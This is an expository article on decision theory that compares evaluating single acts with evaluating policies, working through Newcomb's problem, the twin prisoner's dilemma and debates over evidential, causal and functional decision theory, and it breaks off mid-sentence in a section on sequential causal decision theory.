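# Choosing policies or single acts: decision theory, generalisation and causal consequences

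## Acts, policies and rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Most of it concerns which of the options open to her now has the best prospects. An agent can also ask which general way of choosing would be best to have, and then do whatever it prescribes. The two approaches usually lead to the same act. They lead to different acts in a few much-discussed problems, where the best general way of choosing includes an act that looks like a plain mistake on its own. In some of these problems, another party has predicted what the agent will do. In others, she resembles the people she is dealing with, or she has learned something that the best general plan would have her ignore. Moral philosophers discuss a related puzzle when they ask "what if everyone did that?".

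An *act* is a single option that an agent takes on one occasion, with the information she has at that moment. A *policy* is a function that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Taking an umbrella this morning is an act, while "take it after a forecast of rain and leave it otherwise" is a policy. For an agent who acts repeatedly, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a function from everything that has happened so far to the next act. Because a policy must cover every possible observation, even a small problem can have many policies. In an example from the section *Policies* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, an agent who may or may not have heard a report of fire decides whether to check for smoke, and then whether to call for help. Those two yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 policies.

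A *rule* is a general instruction that covers many occasions or many people, such as "vote" or "keep promises". Rules are looser than policies, which belong to one agent in one decision problem. "Keep promises" leaves open what to do when nobody has promised anything, and it applies to everyone. Evaluating a rule therefore requires first assuming how many people follow it.

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. The rows are acts, the columns are *states* (ways the world might be in the respects that matter), and each cell holds an *outcome*, which is what the agent gets if she does that act in that state. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. An act's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of its state. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before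 making any of the observations in the problem.

The weight on a state must be allowed to vary with the act. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She has overlooked that studying changes her chances of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in its chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives numbers for the case. Passing has a utility of 1 for her if she has studied and 5 if she has not; failing has a utility of −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6. Philosophers disagree about what kind of variation with the act should count.

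### Newcomb's problem

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by how good she expects the outcome to be, given that she does it. The weight on each state is the state's probability conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the states S, U is utility, and P(S | A) equals P(S & A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. The weight on each state is then the probability that the state would obtain if she did the act:

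EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

A > S stands for the conditional "if she did A, S would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Other versions of CDT build the causal facts into the states instead of using such conditionals, but they give the same answers in ordinary cases. It makes no difference which formula the student uses, because studying is evidence of passing precisely because it is a cause of passing.

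In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which the formulas give different results. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

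| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers to suppose that the prediction is almost certainly correct. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which allows an exact calculation if one treats dollars as units of utility. Under EDT, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

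One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes. Under CDT, the probability that the box would be full is the same whichever act she does, since neither act has any influence on it. Call that probability *p*:

One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

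Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of *p*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes and does not need to know how accurate the predictor is. EDT's verdict does depend on accuracy, but with these payoffs one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years without coming near a consensus.

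The *ex ante optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected utility before the agent makes any observation. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a strictly causal ranking of policies can favour two-boxing even long before the agent meets the boxes. If the predictor worked from her DNA at birth, for example, then by the age of twenty she can no longer cause a favourable prediction. Cooper and colleagues therefore count every way in which the prediction depends on the policy, causal or not. The term has this wider sense unless a writer specifies a causal ranking.

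### Why the two questions usually agree

Newcomb's problem is peculiar, so here is an ordinary case. Suppose that wet and dry forecasts are equally likely. The chance of rain is 0.8 after a wet forecast and 0.1 after a dry one. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, since the umbrella is a nuisance to carry. Going without one has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry.

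An agent who chooses act by act compares her two options after each forecast. After a wet forecast, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 and leaving it at home is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she carries it. After a dry forecast, carrying it is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2 and leaving it at home is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she leaves it.

If she chooses a policy before the forecast arrives, she has four to compare, because there are two forecasts and two acts. The expected utility of each policy is the average of its values after the two forecasts.

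| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carry only after a wet forecast | 8.3 |
| Always carry | 6.9 |
| Never carry | 5.5 |
| Carry only after a dry forecast | 4.1 |

The best policy is to carry the umbrella only after a wet forecast, and she does the same if she waits for the forecast and then picks the better act. Without a forecast, her best policy is always to carry the umbrella, which yields 6.9, so using the forecast gains her 1.4.

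The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation she might make:

EU(policy) = Σ P(observation) × EU(the act that the policy assigns to it, given that observation)

Changing what she would do after a wet forecast doesn't affect the term for the dry forecast. She can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately, which is the same as choosing the best act after each observation. Observations with a prior probability of zero are an exception, because what a policy prescribes for them doesn't affect the sum. Working act by act also takes much less work. With ten possible forecasts, she would make ten comparisons instead of ranking 1,024 policies. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* reports that early decision theorists thought any series of decisions over time reduces to a single decision among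 contingency plans.

All this assumes that the policy affects outcomes only through the act the agent actually takes. Neither the clouds nor the forecaster responds to what she would have done after the other forecast. Where this assumption holds, each term of the sum depends only on one act. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT and CDT agree under a different condition, namely that everything correlated with the act is an effect of it, as passing the exam is an effect of studying.

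### What breaks the agreement

The best-known way for a policy to matter apart from the act is for others to predict it, and the predictor need not be supernatural. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. If the car picked a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers could not tell which, the accident figures would presumably favour the careful days by enough to outweigh the slower journeys. But if cars of this type always drive carefully, and everyone knows it, other drivers start to cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys get longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. Comparing single days accurately measures the effect of each day's style but gives the wrong answer about the policy, because other drivers respond to what the car is known to do in general.

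In the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, what happens next depends on the current state and the act. Bell and colleagues add the policy itself as a further input and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields 10 or 0 and two-boxing yields 15 or 5, depending on whether the opaque box is full. An agent may randomise, and the probability *p* that the box is full equals the probability that her policy has her one-box. Whatever her policy, two-boxing yields 5 more on average than one-boxing. But the average payoff of the whole policy is 5 + 5*p*, which rises from 5 for an agent who always two-boxes to 10 for an agent who always one-boxes. An agent who only compares acts under a fixed policy will therefore never discover that changing the policy could raise her average payoff.

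The same effect arises without a prediction when the deciders are similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each confess or stay silent. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a suspect who confesses gets five years if her partner also confesses and goes free if he stays silent. A suspect who stays silent gets eight years if her partner confesses and one if he does not. Confessing is better for her whatever he does. But suppose the partners think alike, so she is 80% confident he will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is then 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. EDT therefore favours silence. CDT favours confession, because her partner is in another room and her choice does not influence his. A policy that both suspects are likely to share has consequences that neither suspect's act has by itself.

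Imperfect memory breaks the condition within a single life. Cooper and colleagues describe a twin, Theodora, who faces the prisoner's dilemma after taking a drug that stops her from forming new memories. She wakes and chooses twice, and because she cannot tell the wakings apart, no policy can assign them different acts. Her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. If her policy is to cooperate with probability 0.9, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Changing her policy alters both factors, while her act at either waking controls only one. The sum in the umbrella case relied on each observation having a single act of its own, but here one observation comes with two acts.

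Whether the best act and the best policy conflict can depend on the decision theory. In the standard Newcomb problem, an agent who follows EDT acts as the ex ante optimal policy prescribes without considering policies, because her act is such strong evidence of what the predictor foresaw. For an agent who follows CDT, the best act and the best policy already conflict in this problem.

### What the agent sets aside

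When the best policy conflicts with the best single act, an agent who follows the policy has to disregard something that would otherwise bear on her choice. Writers may ask her to disregard quite different things, and an argument for disregarding one may not support disregarding another.

An agent may set aside the fact that her act cannot cause the favourable state. The one-boxer does this when she leaves $1,000 behind, knowing that her choice will not put a million dollars in the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still hold that the later act of one-boxing is irrational. To answer them, the one-boxer must explain why something other than causal influence should guide an act. She might appeal to evidence, as EDT does, or to what would follow if her decision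 procedure produced the same choice wherever it runs, as functional decision theory (FDT) does.

She may also set aside what she has already observed. Suppose that both boxes are made of glass and she can see the million. Her act no longer gives her evidence about the contents, so even EDT favours taking both, which gets her a certain $1,001,000 rather than a certain $1,000,000. An agent who still one-boxes because that was the best policy by her prior is choosing *updatelessly*. She ranks policies by the prior and acts on the best one, whatever she has since seen. Someone who one-boxes for evidential reasons when the box is opaque can consistently reject this. To choose updatelessly, she would need a reason to act on probabilities she no longer holds, and the case for EDT over CDT does not supply one.

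Finally, she may set aside what other people will in fact do. Suppose a citizen expects a high turnout and is sure that her own vote will not change the result. If she still asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, she is *generalising*, that is, judging her act by what would happen if everyone, or everyone relevantly similar, did the same. Her staying at home would not cause the others to stay away, and it would not be evidence that they will unless they reason much as she does. Nor has a predictor rewarded her for being a voter. The considerations that favour one-boxing therefore do not obviously apply here, and anyone who thinks she ought to vote because of what would happen if nobody did needs a separate ground for that claim, such as fairness towards those who do vote.

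## Evidential, causal and algorithmic dependence

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory disagree about which links between a choice and the rest of the world ought to count. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the disagreement into one framework by splitting each state of the world into two parts. The *downstream* part consists of the facts that the act causally influences. The *upstream* part, K, consists of all the others. Write V(A, K) for the average utility of doing act A when the upstream facts are K. Then:

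EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A, K)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

EDT and CDT treat the effects of an act identically. They differ only over upstream facts, such as whether the million is already in the box in Newcomb's problem. EDT lets the probability of these facts vary with the act, while CDT holds it fixed. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that FDT has the same equation as CDT but draws the boundary between upstream and downstream differently, counting a fact as downstream if it depends, causally or otherwise, on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The predictor's forecast is upstream of the act of taking the boxes, but FDT counts it as downstream because it depends on that output.

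### Correlation without influence

Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, describe a case without a predictor in which an act is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it. An agent reads that people who take a daily multivitamin get kidney disease much less often than people who don't. A genetic predisposition prevents the disease and also leads people to take vitamins, but the vitamins themselves do not protect anyone. The agent cares a lot about her health and a little about the cost of the pills, and she cannot independently find out whether she has the predisposition.

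| | Has the predisposition | Lacks the predisposition |
|---|---|---|
| Take vitamins | 9 | 0 |
| Do not take them | 10 | 1 |

Suppose that her probability of having the predisposition is 0.6 if she takes vitamins and 0.4 if she does not. Under EDT, the values are:

Taking vitamins: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4

Not taking them: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6

An agent who follows EDT therefore buys the vitamins. Under CDT, the predisposition has the same probability *p* whichever act she chooses. Taking vitamins is then worth 9*p*, and not taking them is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 9*p* + 1. She is better off by 1 without the vitamins, whatever *p* is. Greene and Levinstein report that most philosophers agree with CDT here.

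Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two kinds of weighting with an agent who may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Someone who learns that she took the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. Under CDT, however, the value of taking the $1 depends on what would happen if she took it and everything else stayed as it was, in which case she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100.

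### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that their theory leads anyone to buy the vitamins. The predisposition presumably influences behaviour by giving people an urge to take vitamins. An agent who notices this urge, or "tickle", already has the evidence that her act would otherwise have given her. If her probability of having the predisposition is 0.55 given the urge, it stays at 0.55 whether or not she buys the vitamins. Buying them is then worth 4.95 and not buying them 5.95, so under EDT she doesn't buy them.

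The tickle need not remove the whole correlation, because with these payoffs EDT favours the vitamins only if taking them raises the probability of the predisposition by more than one ninth, compared with not taking them. Figures from the general population also may not apply to her. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about a similar problem, in which an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion, so the correlation must come from people who decide in some other way.

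The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised the defence in the 1980s. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023), Eells assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person do something only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it look like the best act. Once she knows she has these beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle". Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation.

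David Lewis replied that this holds for fully rational agents with complete self-knowledge, but that a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person's choices may depend on something besides her beliefs and desires, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that every decision theory idealises, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each. That is reasonable for comparing the theories, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that her genes affect her shopping in ways she cannot detect.

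Brian Skyrms found a difficulty even for ideal agents. Suppose that someone facing Newcomb's problem begins undecided and keeps shifting her confidence towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and that her act is weaker evidence about the box's contents the surer she is of what she will do. At first one-boxing is strong evidence of the million, so she leans towards it. As she grows surer, the evidence weakens until one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. The two acts then have equal evidential value, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that she would give up. She stays at that point, nearly but never fully certain that she will one-box. If she had begun nearly certain of two-boxing, she would have become fully certain of it.

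Huttegger objects that a tie between two acts is no reason to stop deliberating. If further reflection keeps weakening the correlation, two-boxing becomes the better option, and in his models the agent eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. But he accepts that she may believe the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by reflection, and then the correlation can survive. In Huttegger's terms, such an agent does not see herself as acting with *integrity*, because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and accepted decision rule affects her choice.

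Where the defence succeeds, EDT agrees with CDT about Newcomb's boxes as well as about vitamins. An evidentialist who wants to refuse the vitamins but take only one box must hold that she can detect the influence of her genes by introspection, but not whatever the predictor has noticed about her.

Self-knowledge does not help when the correlation has nothing to do with the causes of the act. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once she has received it, paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is sound, and refusing would be conclusive evidence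 that it has termites. An agent who follows EDT therefore pays, however well she knows herself.

Her payment has no effect on the termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, a policy of refusing costs her *t* × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs the same plus (1 − *t*) × $1,000. Refusing is therefore the optimal policy ex ante, and she refuses under both CDT and FDT. Under EDT she pays, because she weighs her options only after the letter has arrived.

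Isaacs and Levinstein reach a similar verdict without an exotic predictor. In their example, captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light shows red for tails or green for heads, and it is correct with 90% probability. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round also shows red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he will choose the same way each time he sees red.

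John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round after an honest green in the first, so the probability falls to between 0.5 and 0.9. Under EDT he pays, although paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation depends on a disputed view about what someone learns from seeing red "now" when he does not know which round it is. The termite letter is more contrived, but it is the safer example because it does not depend on that view.

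### Twins who share a procedure

These cases suggest that EDT counts too many links, while the twin prisoner's dilemma is a standard reason for thinking that CDT counts too few. In Greene and Levinstein's version, Aomame and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each cares only about her own money. Aomame's payoffs are as follows, and her twin's mirror them.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
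|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | $5 | $0 |
| Aomame defects | $10 | $1 |

Under CDT, the probability that her twin cooperates is the same number *q* whatever Aomame does. Cooperating is worth 5*q*, and defecting is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 9*q* + 1. Defecting is better for every value of *q*, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1.

Under EDT, what matters is the probability *m* that the twins choose alike. If it is the same for both choices, the values are:

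Cooperating: *m* × 5 + (1 − *m*) × 0 = 5*m*

Defecting: *m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × 10 = 10 − 9*m*

Cooperating is better when 14*m* is greater than 10, so the probability of a match must exceed about 0.71. At 0.9, cooperating is worth $4.50 and defecting $1.90. At 0.6, cooperating is worth $3.00 and defecting $4.60, so she defects. The calculation doesn't depend on why the twins tend to match.

Under FDT, it matters why the twins' choices match. Aomame and her twin use the same procedure to decide, like two computers running the same program. The procedure gives the same result in both rooms, so each twin gets $5 if it results in cooperation and $1 if it results in defection. Aomame therefore cooperates. She reasons that she is settling what their shared procedure does, not that she influences her twin or that cooperating is merely a good sign.

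### The formula of functional decision theory

Greene and Levinstein give the expected utility of a single act under FDT as:

EU(A) = Σ P([MyAlg(input) = A] > S) × U(A & S)

MyAlg is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function whose input is a full description of her problem, including her probabilities, utilities and beliefs about what depends on what. The sign > again stands for "if … were so, … would be so". The formula differs from the one for CDT only in the supposition, because an agent following FDT asks what would happen if her algorithm output A on this input, rather than what would happen if she did A. The complete theory ranks whole policies, but the version for single acts is enough for the cases here.

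Yudkowsky and Soares explain the supposition with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet both display 7336. Anyone who supposes that this sum had a different answer must suppose that both displays would differ. But if both calculators happen to be pink, supposing that one were green gives no reason to suppose that the other would be. Yudkowsky and Soares call the kind of link that connects the displays *subjunctive dependence*, and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. Greene and Levinstein use the term *algorithmic dependence* for the non-causal links between decision procedures.

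Aomame evaluates cooperation by supposing that her algorithm outputs "cooperate" on her problem. She then changes whatever depends on that output, including her own act and her twin's, and leaves everything else as it was. The result is $5. She does the same for "defect" and gets $1, so she cooperates.

Under this procedure, supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs "buy the vitamins" changes what she does but not the genes she was born with, so she refuses the vitamins, as she would under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides, so supposing a different output also changes the forecast. One-boxing and two-boxing then have the same expected values as under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

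An agent who follows FDT thus takes one box and also refuses the vitamins. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently combine such choices, because in both problems something beyond her control has already settled the large prize, and she can only accept or decline a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of CDT would treat the two problems differently if she could bind herself early enough. Before the prediction, she would bind herself to one-boxing, because that would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing, but not to taking vitamins, because that would not change her genes. The reply shows that predictors and genes differ in a way that matters for choice, though a causal theorist can still say that the difference disappears once the predictor has made the prediction.

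Algorithmic dependence can also be uncertain. Greene and Levinstein imagine that Aomame plays against Randolf, who chooses at random between CDT and FDT. If he uses CDT, he defects whatever her algorithm does. Suppose that if he uses FDT, his choice matches hers. With the payoffs above and a probability *r* that he uses FDT, cooperating is worth $5 × *r* and defecting is worth $1, so she cooperates if *r* is greater than 0.2.

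### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for each input. If Aomame's algorithm outputs "cooperate" on her problem, it is logically impossible for it to output "defect", just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. To compare her options, she must suppose each output in turn, so one of her suppositions is impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account of counterpossibles exists, and they describe this as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

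Their formal version works around the gap by giving the agent a graph that already shows what would change along with the output. She sets the output directly and recalculates everything that depends on it. A CDT agent uses a causal graph in much the same way. Judea Pearl has shown how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for the graphs that FDT needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. In the story of the twins, the storyteller supplies the graph by stipulating that both women use the same procedure, but in real life Aomame would have to work it out herself.

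In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the paper, Schwarz doubts that anyone could easily fill the gap. He notes that mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial. But in such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

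Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities are incoherent. An agent who supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which rules that output out, so she is certain of some claims without being certain of what they entail. James Joyce proved a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that this theorem also covers FDT, but Schwarz points out that it assumes coherent probabilities.

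It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose that her algorithm gives one output for Newcomb's problem and another for the prisoner's dilemma. When she imagines a different output for Newcomb's problem, she could hold the output for the prisoner's dilemma fixed or let it change too. If it changes, Schwarz argues, she might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the advantages of a different act in the prisoner's dilemma.

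Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps with an agent who does not yet know what her algorithm will do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an agent who is almost certain she will one-box to conclude that the opaque box would probably be empty if she took both boxes. Uncertainty about an unsolved conjecture is a poor model for her reasoning, because she must start from something she believes to be impossible.

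### Small miracles

Greene and Levinstein reply that CDT relies on impossibilities too. Suppose that the laws of nature and the state of the world last week together guarantee that Aomame will defect. If we hold the past fixed and ask what would happen if she cooperated, we have to imagine a small "miracle" that breaks those laws. Neither theory's suppositions could come true, so they think the important question is which suppositions are relevant to a decision.

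Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists imagine the agent's body doing something new while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when they ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine that her decision-making also leads her to take one box. In his view, her brain could have worked differently, even if it would then have been computing a different function.

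The parallel is only partial. A supposition can be useful in making a choice even if it could not come true, so FDT does not fail simply because it uses impossible suppositions. But a small miracle breaks only the laws of nature, so we can describe a world that contains one without contradiction, say what else would be true there and assign coherent probabilities to what would follow. We do not yet know how to do this for a world in which a fixed algorithm gives an output that it does not actually give.

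Some versions of CDT do not need the miracle. Huttegger names Lewis and Skyrms among those who built the causal facts into the states and so did not need such conditionals. Greene and Levinstein add that causal theorists also have unsolved problems, and cite cases of decision instability, in which an act looks worse the more confident the agent is that she will do it. The dispute over those cases is largely about what to do once the expected utilities have been calculated, whereas the problem for FDT is how to calculate them.

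### Identifying algorithms

Even with a full account of counterpossibles, an agent who follows FDT would need to know what else runs her algorithm. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no objective fact about this.

MacAskill asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator may compute the sum and then reverse the sign, in which case the two run different algorithms. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with a dash, in which case the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. MacAskill argues that whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm likewise depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read the predictor's symbols.

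A defender could interpret the symbols by what they do. If the predictor fills the box whenever her model produces a certain mark, then that mark means "one-box". This seems enough for the simplest cases, but it does not answer the whole objection. MacAskill notes that, on most accounts of computation, a single physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's algorithm step for step, she would have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice. Greene and Levinstein let the theorist adjust how similar two procedures must be, but an agent cannot settle what her twin will do by choosing a standard of similarity.

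A predictor may also predict the agent's choice without using anything like the agent's algorithm. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that defenders of FDT should accept this result, but objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

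The suggestion is better than MacAskill allows. The predictor would have filled a Scot's box even if she was a two-boxer, so by taking both boxes she would leave with $1,000 more than Scots who took one. A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is harder to classify, because something like her present procedure produced those choices.

MacAskill uses such intermediate cases to argue that FDT's recommendations jump implausibly. A physical process might influence both whether people one-box and whether the opaque box is full. While the process is only a common cause, FDT recommends two-boxing. But if the process gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor who models the agent, then at some stage a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation to one-boxing.

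EDT also has a switching point, at a predictor accuracy of 50.05%, but the two acts are almost equal in value there. If algorithmic dependence is all or nothing, the jump under FDT is far larger. With a 99% correlation, the advantage goes from $1,000 in favour of two-boxing to $979,000 in favour of one-boxing. Allowing the dependence to come in degrees, as Greene and Levinstein do, could make this change gradual. That would require a measure of how closely two decision procedures are connected, and they acknowledge that the technical details are still missing.

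## What it means to suppose that a policy is adopted

An agent who evaluates policies instead of acts still has to work out what would be different if she had a particular policy. In the multivitamin example, taking multivitamins is a sign of good genes but has no effect on anyone's health. She buys them if she treats a policy of taking them as evidence, just as she would if she judged acts by EDT, but not if she considers only what the policy would cause. EDT and CDT therefore disagree about policies as well as acts. The agent also has to decide from what moment to imagine having the policy.

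### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

EDT divides into two theories when an agent makes several choices in a row. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* models an agent who alternates between acting and observing. A *hidden state*, such as whether the opaque box is full in Newcomb's problem, may influence both what she observes and what she does. She has probabilities for her future acts given each hidden state, so her acts can be evidence about which state is actual.

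Under *action-evidential* decision theory, she predicts her next observation from the history so far and the act she is about to do. Under *policy-evidential* decision theory, she also takes into account what her policy would have her do later. If h is the history, a is her next act and e is the observation that follows, the values are:

Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

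Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, later policy) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here u(e) is the utility that comes with the observation, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy afterwards. Under both theories, she may plan only acts that she will still think best when the time comes. This means she can't plan to do something wildly out of character if it rains, so that having the policy becomes evidence against rain, because she would no longer want to do it if it did rain.

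The two theories can value the same plan very differently. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before she chooses. She initially thinks it equally likely to be full or empty, the predictor is 99% accurate, and looking is not itself evidence about the contents. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice will no longer be evidence about what they contain. Under action-evidential theory, the plan to look and then take both is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Under policy-evidential theory, she also considers that she will take both boxes and that the predictor has probably foreseen this, so the plan is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

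Leaving the box closed and then one-boxing is worth $990,000 under either theory, so in this variant she never looks. If keeping the box closed cost $600,000, that option would be worth $390,000. She would then look under action-evidential theory, but pay to keep the box closed under policy-evidential theory. A causal theorist will think it absurd to pay so much to avoid learning what is already in a box. But if foreseeable acts count as evidence at all, it is hard to see why she should count her next act and ignore the one after it.

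*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* gives its own, less secure example of diverging choices. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes people fond of cats. A doctor can cure her, but seeing the doctor lowers her utility by 4. Without the doctor, an infected person has an 80% chance of falling ill straight away, which lowers her utility by 10, and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy person always meets one. Infected people usually pet the kitten and healthy people usually don't, so an agent who plans not to pet it has some evidence that she is healthy. For her, skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3 under action-evidential theory and −3.5 under policy-evidential theory, so she sees the doctor only under action-evidential theory.

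The difference comes from a quirk in how the model treats people who fall ill straight away. They still get a second act, which has no consequences, and the model gives each of its two options a probability of one half. Only half of these people count as following the policy, so early illness looks rarer than it is. If this second act were certain instead, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1 under policy-evidential theory, and the agent would see the doctor under both theories.

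### Intervening on a policy

Causal theorists replace conditioning with *intervention*. To intervene on a variable in a causal graph is to set its value directly and ignore its usual causes, so that the value is no longer evidence about them. With do(a) standing for an intervention that sets the next act to a, sequential CDT uses the formula:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Proposition 7 of *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that causal decision theory gives the same values whether one intervenes on the next act or on the whole remaining policy. This is because, after any history, the next observation has the same probability under both interventions.

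Two steps are enough to see why. Suppose that the policy prescribes a₁ now and a₂ after the agent observes e₁. Without any intervention, the probability of a whole course of events is a product. It has one factor for the hidden state s, one for each act given its causes, and one for each observation given its causes. Intervening on the policy deletes the factors for the acts. The probability of the first observation is then

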